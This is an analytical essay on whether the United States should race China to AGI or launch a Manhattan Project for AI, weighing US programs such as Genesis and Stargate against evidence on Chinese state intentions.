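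Critics of the latent mobilization argument can therefore ask how long China would need after deciding to mobilize, and whether Americans would notice in time to respond. ChinaTalk suggests watching for the government or major investors to start radically centralizing resources while changing their public tone.

In the third picture, state takeover, Chinese companies compete freely but the government can take whatever they build. Evidence of competition barely weakens this picture, and may even strengthen it if competition produces better models for the government to take. Graylin, who rejects the idea of a state-directed monolith, concedes that the state can direct companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake. Graylin's example is a recent government push for leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

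In that example Beijing influenced a product, and in the Ant Group case it blocked a company. Taking over a laboratory and keeping its researchers productive would be harder, so these cases only partly support the takeover picture. Evidence that Chinese companies are too far behind to have anything decisive to take would weaken that picture more. It would also be weaker if the companies kept publishing their best models' weights, because Beijing would then be seizing something anyone could download.

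The takeover picture also weakens the case for an early American megaproject. If a government can let companies do the work and then step in, the United States may be able to wait as well, since it also has emergency powers. Sullivan and Feldman mention the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president broad authority over industry for national defense.

If being first to AGI does not bring dominance, it matters much less whether China is mobilized, could mobilize or can seize its companies' work.

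### A race or a megaproject

A race-to-dominance strategy means reaching the most advanced AI first and using the lead to secure lasting superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing when its main goal in AI policy is to reach AGI faster than others. Such a country has reason to slow down its rivals and to avoid restricting its own developers, but it doesn't need to run a laboratory, because private companies can build the AI.

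Several advocates want a contest of this kind. The summary of an op-ed by Representative Brian Babin (2026), *Trump sees the China threat*, describes a race that depends on "smart policy, not government control." In a post about what the world might look like in 2028, Anthropic calls for tighter export controls, faster adoption of AI in democracies, and action to stop Chinese labs from copying American models' abilities by training on their outputs. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country can try to keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

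A megaproject is a very large, government-led program with one technical goal. The argument for one also requires the premise that private companies would fall short. Investors might refuse to pay for the last and most expensive stage, or companies might be unable to get enough electricity or protect their models from Chinese spies. These are claims about American companies, and a description of China cannot establish them, because even an enormous Chinese state program could be slower than OpenAI.

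Officials often blur the difference. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the current AI race "Manhattan Project 2," as Gibbons notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), although private companies were doing most of the work. The USCC's program would also rely on companies, and Commissioner Kuiken said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch. A megaproject can use contractors, but the commission's proposal leaves open how much the government would lead and what it would add.

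Sullivan and Feldman describe eight possible worlds, based on whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether breakthroughs will be hard to copy and whether China is racing to the frontier. They raise a megaproject, a "Manhattan Project 2.0", only for the one in which all three answers are yes. If China is not racing, they think the United States would probably not need such a mobilization. If breakthroughs are easy to copy, a single national champion would add little security, because others would soon have whatever it built. Yet they recommend some form of racing in several of the other worlds, so an argument against a megaproject may not weaken the case for racing.

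Even in the world where Sullivan and Feldman would consider a megaproject, they do not assume that the government should merge the labs. One developer would be easier to guard, but several competing ones might get results faster.

### Five likely premises, one less likely conclusion

The argument works only if every premise is true, so small doubts add up. If someone gives each of the five premises an 80 percent chance of being true, independent of the others, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Each premise would need a chance of about 87 percent to bring the total to 50 percent. The argument for a megaproject needs a sixth premise, that private companies would fall short, and at 80 percent this lowers the total to 26 percent. These figures measure only how much this argument supports its conclusion, since the United States might have other reasons to race.

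The premises are connected, because a government that badly wanted AGI would be more likely to organize companies and spend heavily. If the chances of coordination and resources each rise to 90 percent when the aim premise is true, the probability that all five premises are true rises from 33 to about 41 percent.

By contrast, the remedy premise is less likely if the stakes premise is true. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that motivate a race to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous, since a technology powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state would threaten its owner if the owner lost control of it. A reader persuaded by this might give the remedy premise only a 40 percent chance if the stakes premise is true, which would lower the total from 41 to about 21 percent.

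American policy can also change how likely the premises are to be true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races may convince its opponent that it must race too. An American race could therefore make the aim premise true when it had been false, and multiplying fixed probabilities for the premises cannot account for this.

Some people would want the US to race whatever China was doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view as a prisoner's dilemma. A country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. The scores are made up, and only their order matters. Racing scores higher whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0), so the facts about China don't affect the decision.

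Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the score for racing alone to 3 because they doubt the winner would dominate, and the score for a two-sided race to 1 because it is dangerous. On the new scores, racing is better only if the rival races. An accurate description of China therefore matters most to people who think racing has serious dangers.

### The insurance reply

An advocate can accept a total of 33 percent, or much less, and still want to race. A modest chance of catastrophic defeat may justify a large effort to prevent it, just as people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. Amadori and colleagues find that supporters of an American-led coalition usually argue this way, presenting a race as something democracies must do to improve their chances, with no guarantee of success.

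The reply is right that policymakers need not think a disaster likely before they act. The Manhattan Project was partly insurance against a German bomb. Hitler had decided against a crash program in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), so the fear that helped start the project was mistaken. But building the bomb could still have been reasonable for a government that had to decide before it knew this.

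The value of insurance also depends on how much protection it gives. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophic defeat if the United States does not race and *r* the chance if it does. Let *L* be the loss from defeat, *C* the cost of the effort, and *q* the added chance that racing causes some other catastrophe with loss *M*. Racing is worthwhile if

(*p* − *r*) × *L* > *C* + *q* × *M*.

Suppose racing would cut the chance of defeat from 10 percent to 4 percent, a gain of 6 percentage points. If defeat would be bad enough, that gain could justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Now suppose the other catastrophe would be as bad as defeat. The United States is still safer on balance if racing adds 2 points to the chance of that catastrophe, but it is worse off if racing adds 8, even before counting the money spent.

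The insurance reply therefore works only if racing doesn't create risks comparable to those it removes. Insuring a house doesn't make it more likely to burn down, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would raise the chances of several catastrophes, including preventive war and loss of control over AGI. An advocate who takes a 5 percent chance of Chinese domination seriously must take a 5 percent chance of losing control just as seriously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether to race against an opponent who is certain to race regardless, because they consider that certainty unrealistic.

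Aschenbrenner answers that a long lead would give the United States time for safety work, but he also thinks the risks are greatest in a close race. His view implies that racing is good insurance only if it puts the United States well ahead, and that it could backfire if it prompted China to catch up.

Cheaper measures might also provide much of the protection. Sullivan and Feldman advise the government to plan for the world it thinks most likely, hedge against the worst ones, and identify which policies it could reverse if conditions changed. They also want intelligence agencies to watch for shifts in Chinese investment. CNAS wants the government to track the inputs to AGI and to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. That preparation would help only if the United States could survive coming second. Monitoring is most valuable if China would need years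 of visible construction to catch up, but the warning might come too late if Chinese spies could steal a finished American model.

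## What a Manhattan Project for AI would mean

The Manhattan Project differed from ordinary government research in six ways, and AI development today shares few of them.

| Feature | The Manhattan Project | AI development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The US Army, from 1942 | Several competing companies |
| Secrecy | Most workers and members of Congress did not know the purpose | Companies guard their methods but sell the results to the public |
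| Deliverable | A working bomb | AGI, for which no agreed test exists |
| Technical routes | Plutonium, and three ways of enriching uranium | Mostly variants of one design |
| Materials | A top wartime priority rating | Companies bid against one another for chips and power |
| Cost | About $2 billion, or $36 billion in 2025 dollars | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly private |

Contractors did much of the work on the original Manhattan Project. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, and the University of California managed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The Army paid them and owned what they produced. A program that relies on companies, as the USCC's would, could therefore resemble the original if the government owned the result. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* calls for "acquiring" AGI but does not specify who would own the model.

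In 1942 nobody knew which method would produce enough material for a bomb, so the Army paid for several. It also had first claim on scarce supplies. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent it more than 14,000 tons of silver to wind into electromagnets. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that too much private AI investment goes to generative AI built on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They want public money for other approaches, partly so that China cannot surprise the United States with a better one.

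The Manhattan Project's secrecy was less effective than its reputation suggests. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. The leak is an awkward precedent for Aschenbrenner's claim in *Situational Awareness* that security alone is in some sense reason enough for a government project. A government project might still leak less than a company.

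### What the government would add

Estimates of the Manhattan Project's cost as a share of GDP depend on the measure. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, the source of the table's $36 billion estimate, puts it at 0.9 percent, which is roughly the whole cost divided by one year's GDP. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, gives 0.4 percent because it measures spending in the peak year. Spending 0.4 percent of today's GDP would come to about $122 billion a year.

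Private companies already spend on that scale, so a government program would have to add something besides money. OpenAI and its partners planned to put $500 billion into their Stargate data centers over four years, an average of $125 billion a year.

Berg and Ho define an AI Manhattan Project as one that the government starts, that pools private computing power, and that spends about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They estimate that with $244 billion a year, equal to NASA's peak share of GDP, it could train a model by the end of 2027 with about 10,000 times the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4. Pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. Berg and Ho assume ample political support, and they caution that developers need to run smaller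 experiments before a very large training run, a delay that extra chips would not eliminate.

### Three possible designs

In a government-owned laboratory, officials would direct the research and the state would own the model. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how the government might come close to this without buying any companies. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential goods and compel companies to accept national defense contracts. The government could in effect ban rival projects by taking the chips needed for the largest training runs. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but that experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

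A consortium would bring private labs together under contract. Aschenbrenner suggests a joint venture of AI labs, cloud companies and the government, and compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. But Boeing and Lockheed are separate companies that compete for the Pentagon's business, so the comparison fits a looser arrangement than the merger of labs he predicts.

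Companies would need a reason to join. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists payments, extra computing power, help with security, patriotism and legal requirements as possible incentives, although Barnett and Scher consider a national project unacceptably dangerous. Some companies might resist. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum. The company's chief executive had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*).

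Antitrust law could be another obstacle, since a consortium would require competitors to cooperate. The Defense Production Act's "voluntary agreements" might offer a way around it. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official wants to use these agreements to let defense suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude" on supply problems. The official was not discussing AI labs, but the government could try the same approach with them.

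In the loosest design, the government would lend money, commit to purchases and move orders up suppliers' queues, while each company kept its own staff and models and continued to compete. The USCC's two proposed instruments fit this design best because neither would merge the labs. Such a program could speed up construction, but it would not bring the gain that Berg and Ho expect from pooling.

### How the USCC's instruments would work

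Federal agencies can normally commit only money that Congress has already appropriated, often one year at a time. Multiyear contracting authority lets an agency agree to several years of purchases at once and pay a cancellation charge if Congress later withholds the money. The Pentagon buys submarines and aircraft this way because manufacturers are more willing to invest in equipment if they expect several years of orders. A data center company could show such a contract to its lenders before building a site.

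The authority would matter most for projects that private investors would not finance, but the USCC did not identify any. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy.

DX is a rating the government attaches to purchase orders under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. The NDIA, a defense industry association, says most Pentagon orders have the lower rating, DO, and very few programs get DX. When necessary to meet a delivery date, a supplier must fill DX orders before DO orders, and DO orders before commercial ones. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers. According to an older Department of Defense list of approved programs, which included a national reconnaissance program, only the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can approve a DX rating.

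Suppose a gas turbine manufacturer has a two-year backlog. A DX order due in six months would go ahead of an electric utility's order, so the utility would wait longer. The rating would not pay for the turbine or increase the number the factory could make.

A DX rating would be of limited use for AI. The USCC wanted it for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem," which could include chips, cables, cooling equipment and turbines. All DX orders rank equally, so if every AI company's orders had the rating, AI companies would move ahead of other customers but not of each other. American priority ratings also don't bind factories in Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The US government could claim the chips that Nvidia had for sale, but it could not use the rating to make TSMC produce more.

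### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." McKenzie (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that officials also compared the mission's scale to that of the Apollo program.

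The order describes a race for "global technology dominance" in AI but mentions neither China nor AGI. It directs the Energy Department to build a computing platform where scientists can train models on federal data and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the aim is to double American scientific productivity within a decade.

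In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose its first 278 Genesis Mission projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest will receive $60 million over three years to help deliver nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. Twelve more awards in October, totaling $159 million, went to projects on subjects such as fusion, enzymes and RNA.

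The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" for AI that the funded projects apply to particular scientific problems. A reader in Beijing who took the title literally might think Washington had started a program to build superintelligence. American readers can make the same mistake with the Chinese term *tongyong*.

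The Genesis Mission's budget is small for something called a Manhattan Project. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that the White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft in November 2026 included up to about $468 million for work related to Genesis, less than 0.4 percent of the $122 billion needed to match the Manhattan Project's peak year.

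Other commitments are larger. About 15 federal agencies have pledged more than $5 billion, and companies have pledged $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other support. Even if they provided all of this in one year, its share of GDP would be about 6 percent of the Manhattan Project's peak share. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that a lack of money was keeping it from having the effect it should. He has disputed reports that his office is diverting money from other research. If those reports are accurate, some of the mission's funding is not new.

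Genesis is government-led, but it is neither very large nor aimed at a single technical goal, so it does not meet the definition of a megaproject. It has more in common with China's 2017 AI plan, which also announced a national ambition, listed many research fields and left much of the funding to others.

### Stargate

OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced the $500 billion Stargate plan at the White House in January 2025, but private investors and lenders were to finance it. Eighteen months later, the plan faced serious risks, according to ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), and its backers still had to show that they could turn it into working data centers.

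Stargate Frontier, a campus in Texas, was well under construction by October 2026. In November, state regulators approved a gas plant there with 620 engines and a capacity of about 2.6 gigawatts (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*). For comparison, Berg and Ho calculated that their hypothetical national project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. In August, OpenAI leased a campus planned for 10 gigawatts (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

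No single owner controls all of Stargate. Vantage Data Centers is building Frontier for OpenAI, and VoltaGrid holds the permit for the gas plant. At a site in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Stargate also has no general priority for resources. For two months in 2026, Texas stopped approving gas plants for data centers, and the governor-elect has promised to pause all data center permits until the state has new safeguards.

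Stargate is large enough to be a megaproject, but the government does not lead it. It also serves one developer while rivals build their own data centers, so it provides little of the consolidation in Berg and Ho's definition. Its size weakens the argument that only a government could pay for AI on this scale, but does not affect the argument that only a government could protect the models from spies.

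### Apollo as the alternative

Chessen, a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, support a national AGI program but would model it on the Apollo program, which civilians ran in public, rather than the Manhattan Project. They expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology, useful in countless fields, and think a secret military project with a single purpose would be a poor way to develop it.

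Public trust is a large part of Chessen and Martell's case. By their count, nuclear power has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet it lost public support because people associated it with bombs and feared radiation. They expect secret, centralized work on AGI to arouse similar suspicion. They also doubt that the United States would win a contest that depended only on building, since China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was expanding its power generation five times as fast as the United States.

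Their program would have seven objectives: alternative research, spreading AI through society, developing civilian applications, funding safety and security work, building up national data, expanding energy production and conducting diplomacy with China. This is much broader than Apollo. In 1961, President Kennedy gave Apollo the single goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home by the end of the decade. He chose that goal largely to beat the Soviet Union, so the Apollo model does not avoid a race.

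The alternative could also cost more than Chessen and Martell suggest. They put both historical programs at about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, but Berg and Ho's figure for NASA at its peak is twice that. Openness also conflicts with security. Chessen and Martell want both, because they think a single model could cost $100 billion to train by 2027 and would need protection from theft. The government could guard a model's weights while publishing research and promoting the model's use, but officials would have to decide which research was safe to publish.

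### Critics of the nuclear analogy

In September 2026, Gibbons argued that nuclear analogies were misleading AI policy. An American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly personal decision to release a powerful model. Gibbons finds this comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. But a nuclear launch can kill millions of people within half an hour, while a released model causes harm later, when people misuse it. Even if the government tightly controlled the decision to release a model, it would not control what millions of users then did with it.

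In *AI Is Not the New Manhattan Project*, an October column in the Financial Times, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects that the analogy makes the present look better than it is. The Manhattan Project was a model of state-led industrial policy and opened an era of government-funded science that, in Tooze's view, the Trump administration opposes. AI grew out of search engines and advertising algorithms, and executives with enormous conflicts of interest are in charge of it. Tooze also points out that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities, but the danger to civilization came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.

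A defender can accept most of Tooze's description and still want the project. Aschenbrenner wants the government to take charge because private executives now run AI, so the current lack of a public chain of command doesn't undermine his argument for creating one. He can also answer Chessen and Martell's complaint about a single military use by pointing to Boeing, which developed the B-29 bomber for the military in a program that cost more than the Manhattan Project, and later drew on its work on bombers for the 707 airliner.

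Gibbons' worry about concentrated power is harder to answer. A government project would take decisions away from several chief executives and might give them to one president. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to block the training of new models. Such a board would be a real check, but no independent body had a similar veto over the Manhattan Project, so a defender who adopted the idea would depart from the original in an important way.

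The analogy is also little help in deciding when the work is finished. In July 1945 the Army exploded a test device in New Mexico and knew that its design worked. AGI has no equivalent test, so officials could disagree about whether an American or Chinese project had succeeded.

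## Whether the Chinese state is trying to build AGI

The Chinese government funds institutes whose stated purpose is to build AGI, but its national plans focus far more on spreading AI through the economy. People who disagree about whether the state is trying to build AGI often accept both facts. They differ on whether the institutes reflect a national priority, as the argument for a US race or megaproject requires, or one research interest among many.

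### Three national documents

On April 25, 2025, Xi Jinping presided over a Politburo study session on AI, the first since October 2018. State media publish only a summary of Xi's remarks at these sessions. According to *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said China must draw on its "new system for mobilizing the resources nationwide," become self-reliant in AI and prioritize practical applications.

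The "new system" is an updated version of the whole-of-nation system. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, explains in DigiChina's *Forum* that it combines strong state support with an acceptance that the market delivers the breakthroughs. Because of the link to the whole-of-nation system, an American reader could easily take the phrase as an order for a Manhattan Project. Loke concluded that DeepSeek's success had not changed Beijing's strategy. CSET's summary of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) highlights Xi's calls for better domestic chips and software, for AI in scientific research, and for new laws and risk monitoring. Chan points out in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) that Xi did not mention AGI.

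Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation nevertheless calls the session a "tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon," because Xi urged the Politburo to win the advantage in AI and asked for advances in basic theory. But Xi had also asked for breakthroughs in basic theory in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so the request is weak evidence that DeepSeek had persuaded him that AGI was within reach.

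In August 2025 the State Council (2025) set out AI Plus, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its main targets are for how widely AI is used. The "penetration rate" of AI agents and new smart devices (which include AI-equipped phones, cars and home appliances) should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China could meet both targets with the AI models it already has.

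Chan finds no direct reference to AGI in AI Plus. The State Council did ask for basic research, "multi-path technology exploration" and very large computing clusters, all of which would help an ordinary AI industry as well as an AGI program. Johnson, however, argues that the State Council in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark. This argument relies partly on Johnson's own paraphrase, in which the State Council wants companies whose operating logics are "rooted in general intelligence." In CSET's translation, the companies' logic is "based on AI."

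The 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy from 2026 to 2030, came out in March 2026 and refers to general AI. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one. In Euclera's English translation, a sentence about algorithms encourages work on AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI." The Chinese sentence, quoted in a forum post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has no word for "actively."

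Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That is true only if you don't count the 2017 AI plan, which used the same Chinese term in passing. Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina forum, thinks the sentence on pathways is as close as the plan comes to AGI. But the plan's list of brain science projects comes at least as close, because it includes a project to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system." The list places this project after new treatments for brain diseases and gives no budget or date for it.

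The plan's most urgent language, a promise of "unconventional measures", covers computer chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but not AI models. The plan proposes only feasibility studies for ultra-large computing clusters, and a government racing to build AGI would probably be further along.

One participant in the forum argued that the mention still matters, because five-year plans usually shape the criteria for promoting provincial leaders. That is reasonable for the plan in general, but Beijing would struggle to grade a governor on exploring a pathway, which is harder to measure than how many factories use AI. Costigan also notes that AGI is absent from the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, and infers that officials see it as a longer-term goal.

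### The Chinese term in official use

Officials have used *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, in some important texts and left it out of others.

| Date | Text | Use of the term |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI plan | Once, in a line about mathematical models |
| Spring 2023 | Summary of a Politburo meeting | Yes, as something to develop |
| May 2023 | Beijing city government's AI measures | Yes, in the title |
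| April 2025 | Summary of Xi's remarks to the Politburo | No |
| August 2025 | AI Plus | No |
| March 2026 | Government work report | No |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Yes, as something to explore |

The 2023 meeting was the first time China's top leaders used the term, according to ChinaTalk. Party newspapers often clarify such phrases, and a couple of months later People's Daily ran an article on the difference between "specialized" and "general" AI. Chan and the skeptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate both take the article as evidence that the leaders meant general-purpose AI.

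The passage Chan translates is less clear than that. Its author equates general AI with "strong AI," a common name for human-level AI, and describes systems that generalize as people do and solve unfamiliar problems creatively. But the example, a system that combines text, images and speech and applies past experience to a new task, fits a good chatbot about as well as it fits AGI. The passage doesn't mention AI that outperforms people at everything or takes over AI research.

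Context makes other uses of the term easier to interpret. In the funding round that named AGI as a focus, the industry ministry grouped it with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. In Anhui province, a competition for "general AI" drew more than 300 teams, and winners could get subsidies if they set up locally. Chan finds that local governments use the terms for AI and AGI almost interchangeably. BIGAI, the state-backed institute in Beijing, aims more specifically to create agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which "general-purpose AI" would describe poorly.

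Qian suggests in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* that people should settle what they mean by AGI, and whose opinion they want, before asking whether China takes it seriously. Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that advertises itself as being "all about bubbles." William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who think China is pursuing AGI, also worry about confusion over the term. They list it first among the misconceptions in CSET's *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*.

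### The case that Beijing is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk and governance, argued with Loke in The Wire China in September 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI." They saw no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project, and wrote that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target and might not even consider it desirable. The leaders wanted AI to help the economy move away from low-cost exports. The policy advisers who doubted that AGI was imminent saw current methods as a promising step, but probably not enough.

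The Five-Year Plan, published six months later, slightly weakens their argument because it now lists exploring general AI as a national task, though still without a target.

Chan offers three reasons why Beijing might pass up a race that many in Washington consider decisive. Chinese officials are unsure that today's methods will lead to AGI soon. They also don't expect the country that gets there first to win everything. Finally, they see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and "nobody 'won' the internet."

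Much of Chan's evidence for the second reason comes from researchers. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, told a summit at Tsinghua University that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once someone has shown it works. This is indirect evidence about officials, and critics would object if an advocate of racing cited a company scientist to show what the Politburo thinks.

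In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan said that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry were competing instead to make AI efficient, get people to use it and build it into physical products. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, also by Chan, adds that they do so partly out of necessity. American export controls and a shortage of capital prevent Chinese companies from matching their rivals' computing power. This makes the companies' behavior harder to interpret, because a developer that economizes because it cannot buy enough chips may still want AGI as much as OpenAI does.

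Chan has better evidence from a case in which Beijing had a choice. When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government that thought AGI was a year or two away would probably have bought every chip it could, while one that expected a long contest might accept fewer chips now to gain independence later. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against a sprint to AGI than against a long-term aim of building it.

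Chinese regulators have also been willing to slow their own companies. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a license to release it to the general public. ChinaTalk's believer answers that officials can be cautious about AGI precisely because they believe in it. That is possible, but officials who thought the first country to reach AGI would dominate the others should have been reluctant to delay a Chinese company for months.

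In early 2025, ChinaTalk judged that the skeptic had the stronger case overall because it found no clear evidence that senior Chinese policymakers expected AGI soon. It warned that the situation could change.

### The case that AGI is a state goal

Some Chinese executives are clear about what they mean by AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that "our destination is AGI," using the English acronym. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI a certainty in a 2025 speech. He defined it as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities and expected its successors to improve themselves. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a similar ambition at Zhipu and disputes the idea that DeepSeek is the only Chinese lab focused on AGI. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, is more doubtful and has said that today's most powerful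 AI is far from AGI.

Wu also has a commercial reason to want AGI. He estimated that it could match more than 80 percent of human capabilities, and since wages make up about half of global GDP, he expected it to create the world's largest industry.

These statements bear on the state's aims only through officials' responses to them. Within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Officials were evidently comfortable honoring an entrepreneur who wanted AGI. But hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD had the most prestigious seats at Xi's meeting, and Li's discussion with Liang seems to have produced only familiar promises about applying AI.

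State-backed institutes are better evidence of what the state wants, because officials chose to support them. According to a BIGAI brochure from July 2026, the institute and Peking University set up a state key laboratory for general AI in 2023, and a training program began that year with the Education Ministry's support. In 2024 BIGAI presented Tongtong, an AI agent in the form of a little girl, as the world's first "general intelligent" agent, and Beijing's city government included Tongtong in its annual work report. Chongqing also has an institute for general AI, and a leading university in Hefei recently opened an AGI research center.

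Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China, has made the most detailed argument that the state is pursuing AGI. He, Chang and Daniel Chou argue in CSET's study of Wuhan that China is testing a route to AGI that Americans overlook because they focus on large language models.

The route relies on "embodiment," in which a system acts in a real or simulated environment, observes the results and adjusts. Most language models instead learn mainly from a fixed collection of text. The embodied system's designers give it values in advance, which motivate it to explore and are supposed to keep its conclusions acceptable to the Communist Party.

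Wuhan has two projects of this kind. One is a platform, announced by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei in 2021, that supplies AI models to the city's companies and researchers. Peking University leads the other, with BIGAI's director, Song-Chun Zhu, as chief scientist. Its team is building a "large-scale social simulator," a virtual society of millions of people in which officials could try out policies, track the movement of crowds and look for early signs of trouble. CSET reports that the developers expect the AI to become more intelligent as it deals with more of human life, and that they see Wuhan as a first step toward deploying it across China.

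If Hannas and his colleagues are right, some of the critics' evidence is less convincing. Zhu is pursuing a "small data, big tasks" approach, so someone who looked only for enormous data centers could miss it.

Hannas and his colleagues can also cite official statements. In March 2024, Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science and technology, called for exploring general AI through multiple paths. In January 2025, the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, published a guide to AGI projects that included "humanlike" learning frameworks. The references to multiple paths in AI Plus and to pathways in the Five-Year Plan suggest that pursuing more than one approach has lasting support in the government.

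Supporting research is far from making it a national priority. CSET says in its study that the national government shares DeepSeek's aim of building AGI, but for this it cites only DeepSeek's description of itself and an earlier CSET report on Chinese institutions. Much of what CSET reports about the simulator comes from its developers, who have an interest in making it sound important. The Chinese government would also have uses for a tool that predicts crowd movements and the spread of rumors even if it never led to AGI.

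The evidence from robotics has similar problems. *China's Embodied AI*, by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, describes a nationwide move toward AI in robots, drones and vehicles as a critical pathway to AGI. Chan describes the same push as a way to profit from China's strength in manufacturing. The science foundation's guide includes some grants for machines that learn general skills, which favors Hannas's reading. But China also gives plenty of support to delivery vehicles and robots on car assembly lines, and that favors Chan's.

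Johnson rightly answers critics who cite AI Plus that a government can spread today's AI and work on AGI at the same time. Johnson also argues that Beijing expects each effort to help the other, with applications bringing in money and political support while research secures control of the technology. Johnson still needs separate evidence that Beijing is working on AGI, and some of Johnson's evidence is weak. In June 2025 the industry ministry discussed "general large models and industry-specific large models," and Johnson concluded that AGI had entered national industrial strategy. But "general" here most naturally describes a model that isn't specific to one industry.

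Stronger evidence comes from Gao Wen, a computer scientist who once briefed Xi on AI. He wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was in transition "from weak AI to strong AI" and called AI a strategic high ground in great-power competition. So at least one person with access to the top leadership has connected human-level AI with national rivalry, though Xi may not share his view.

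### A secret or undecided aim

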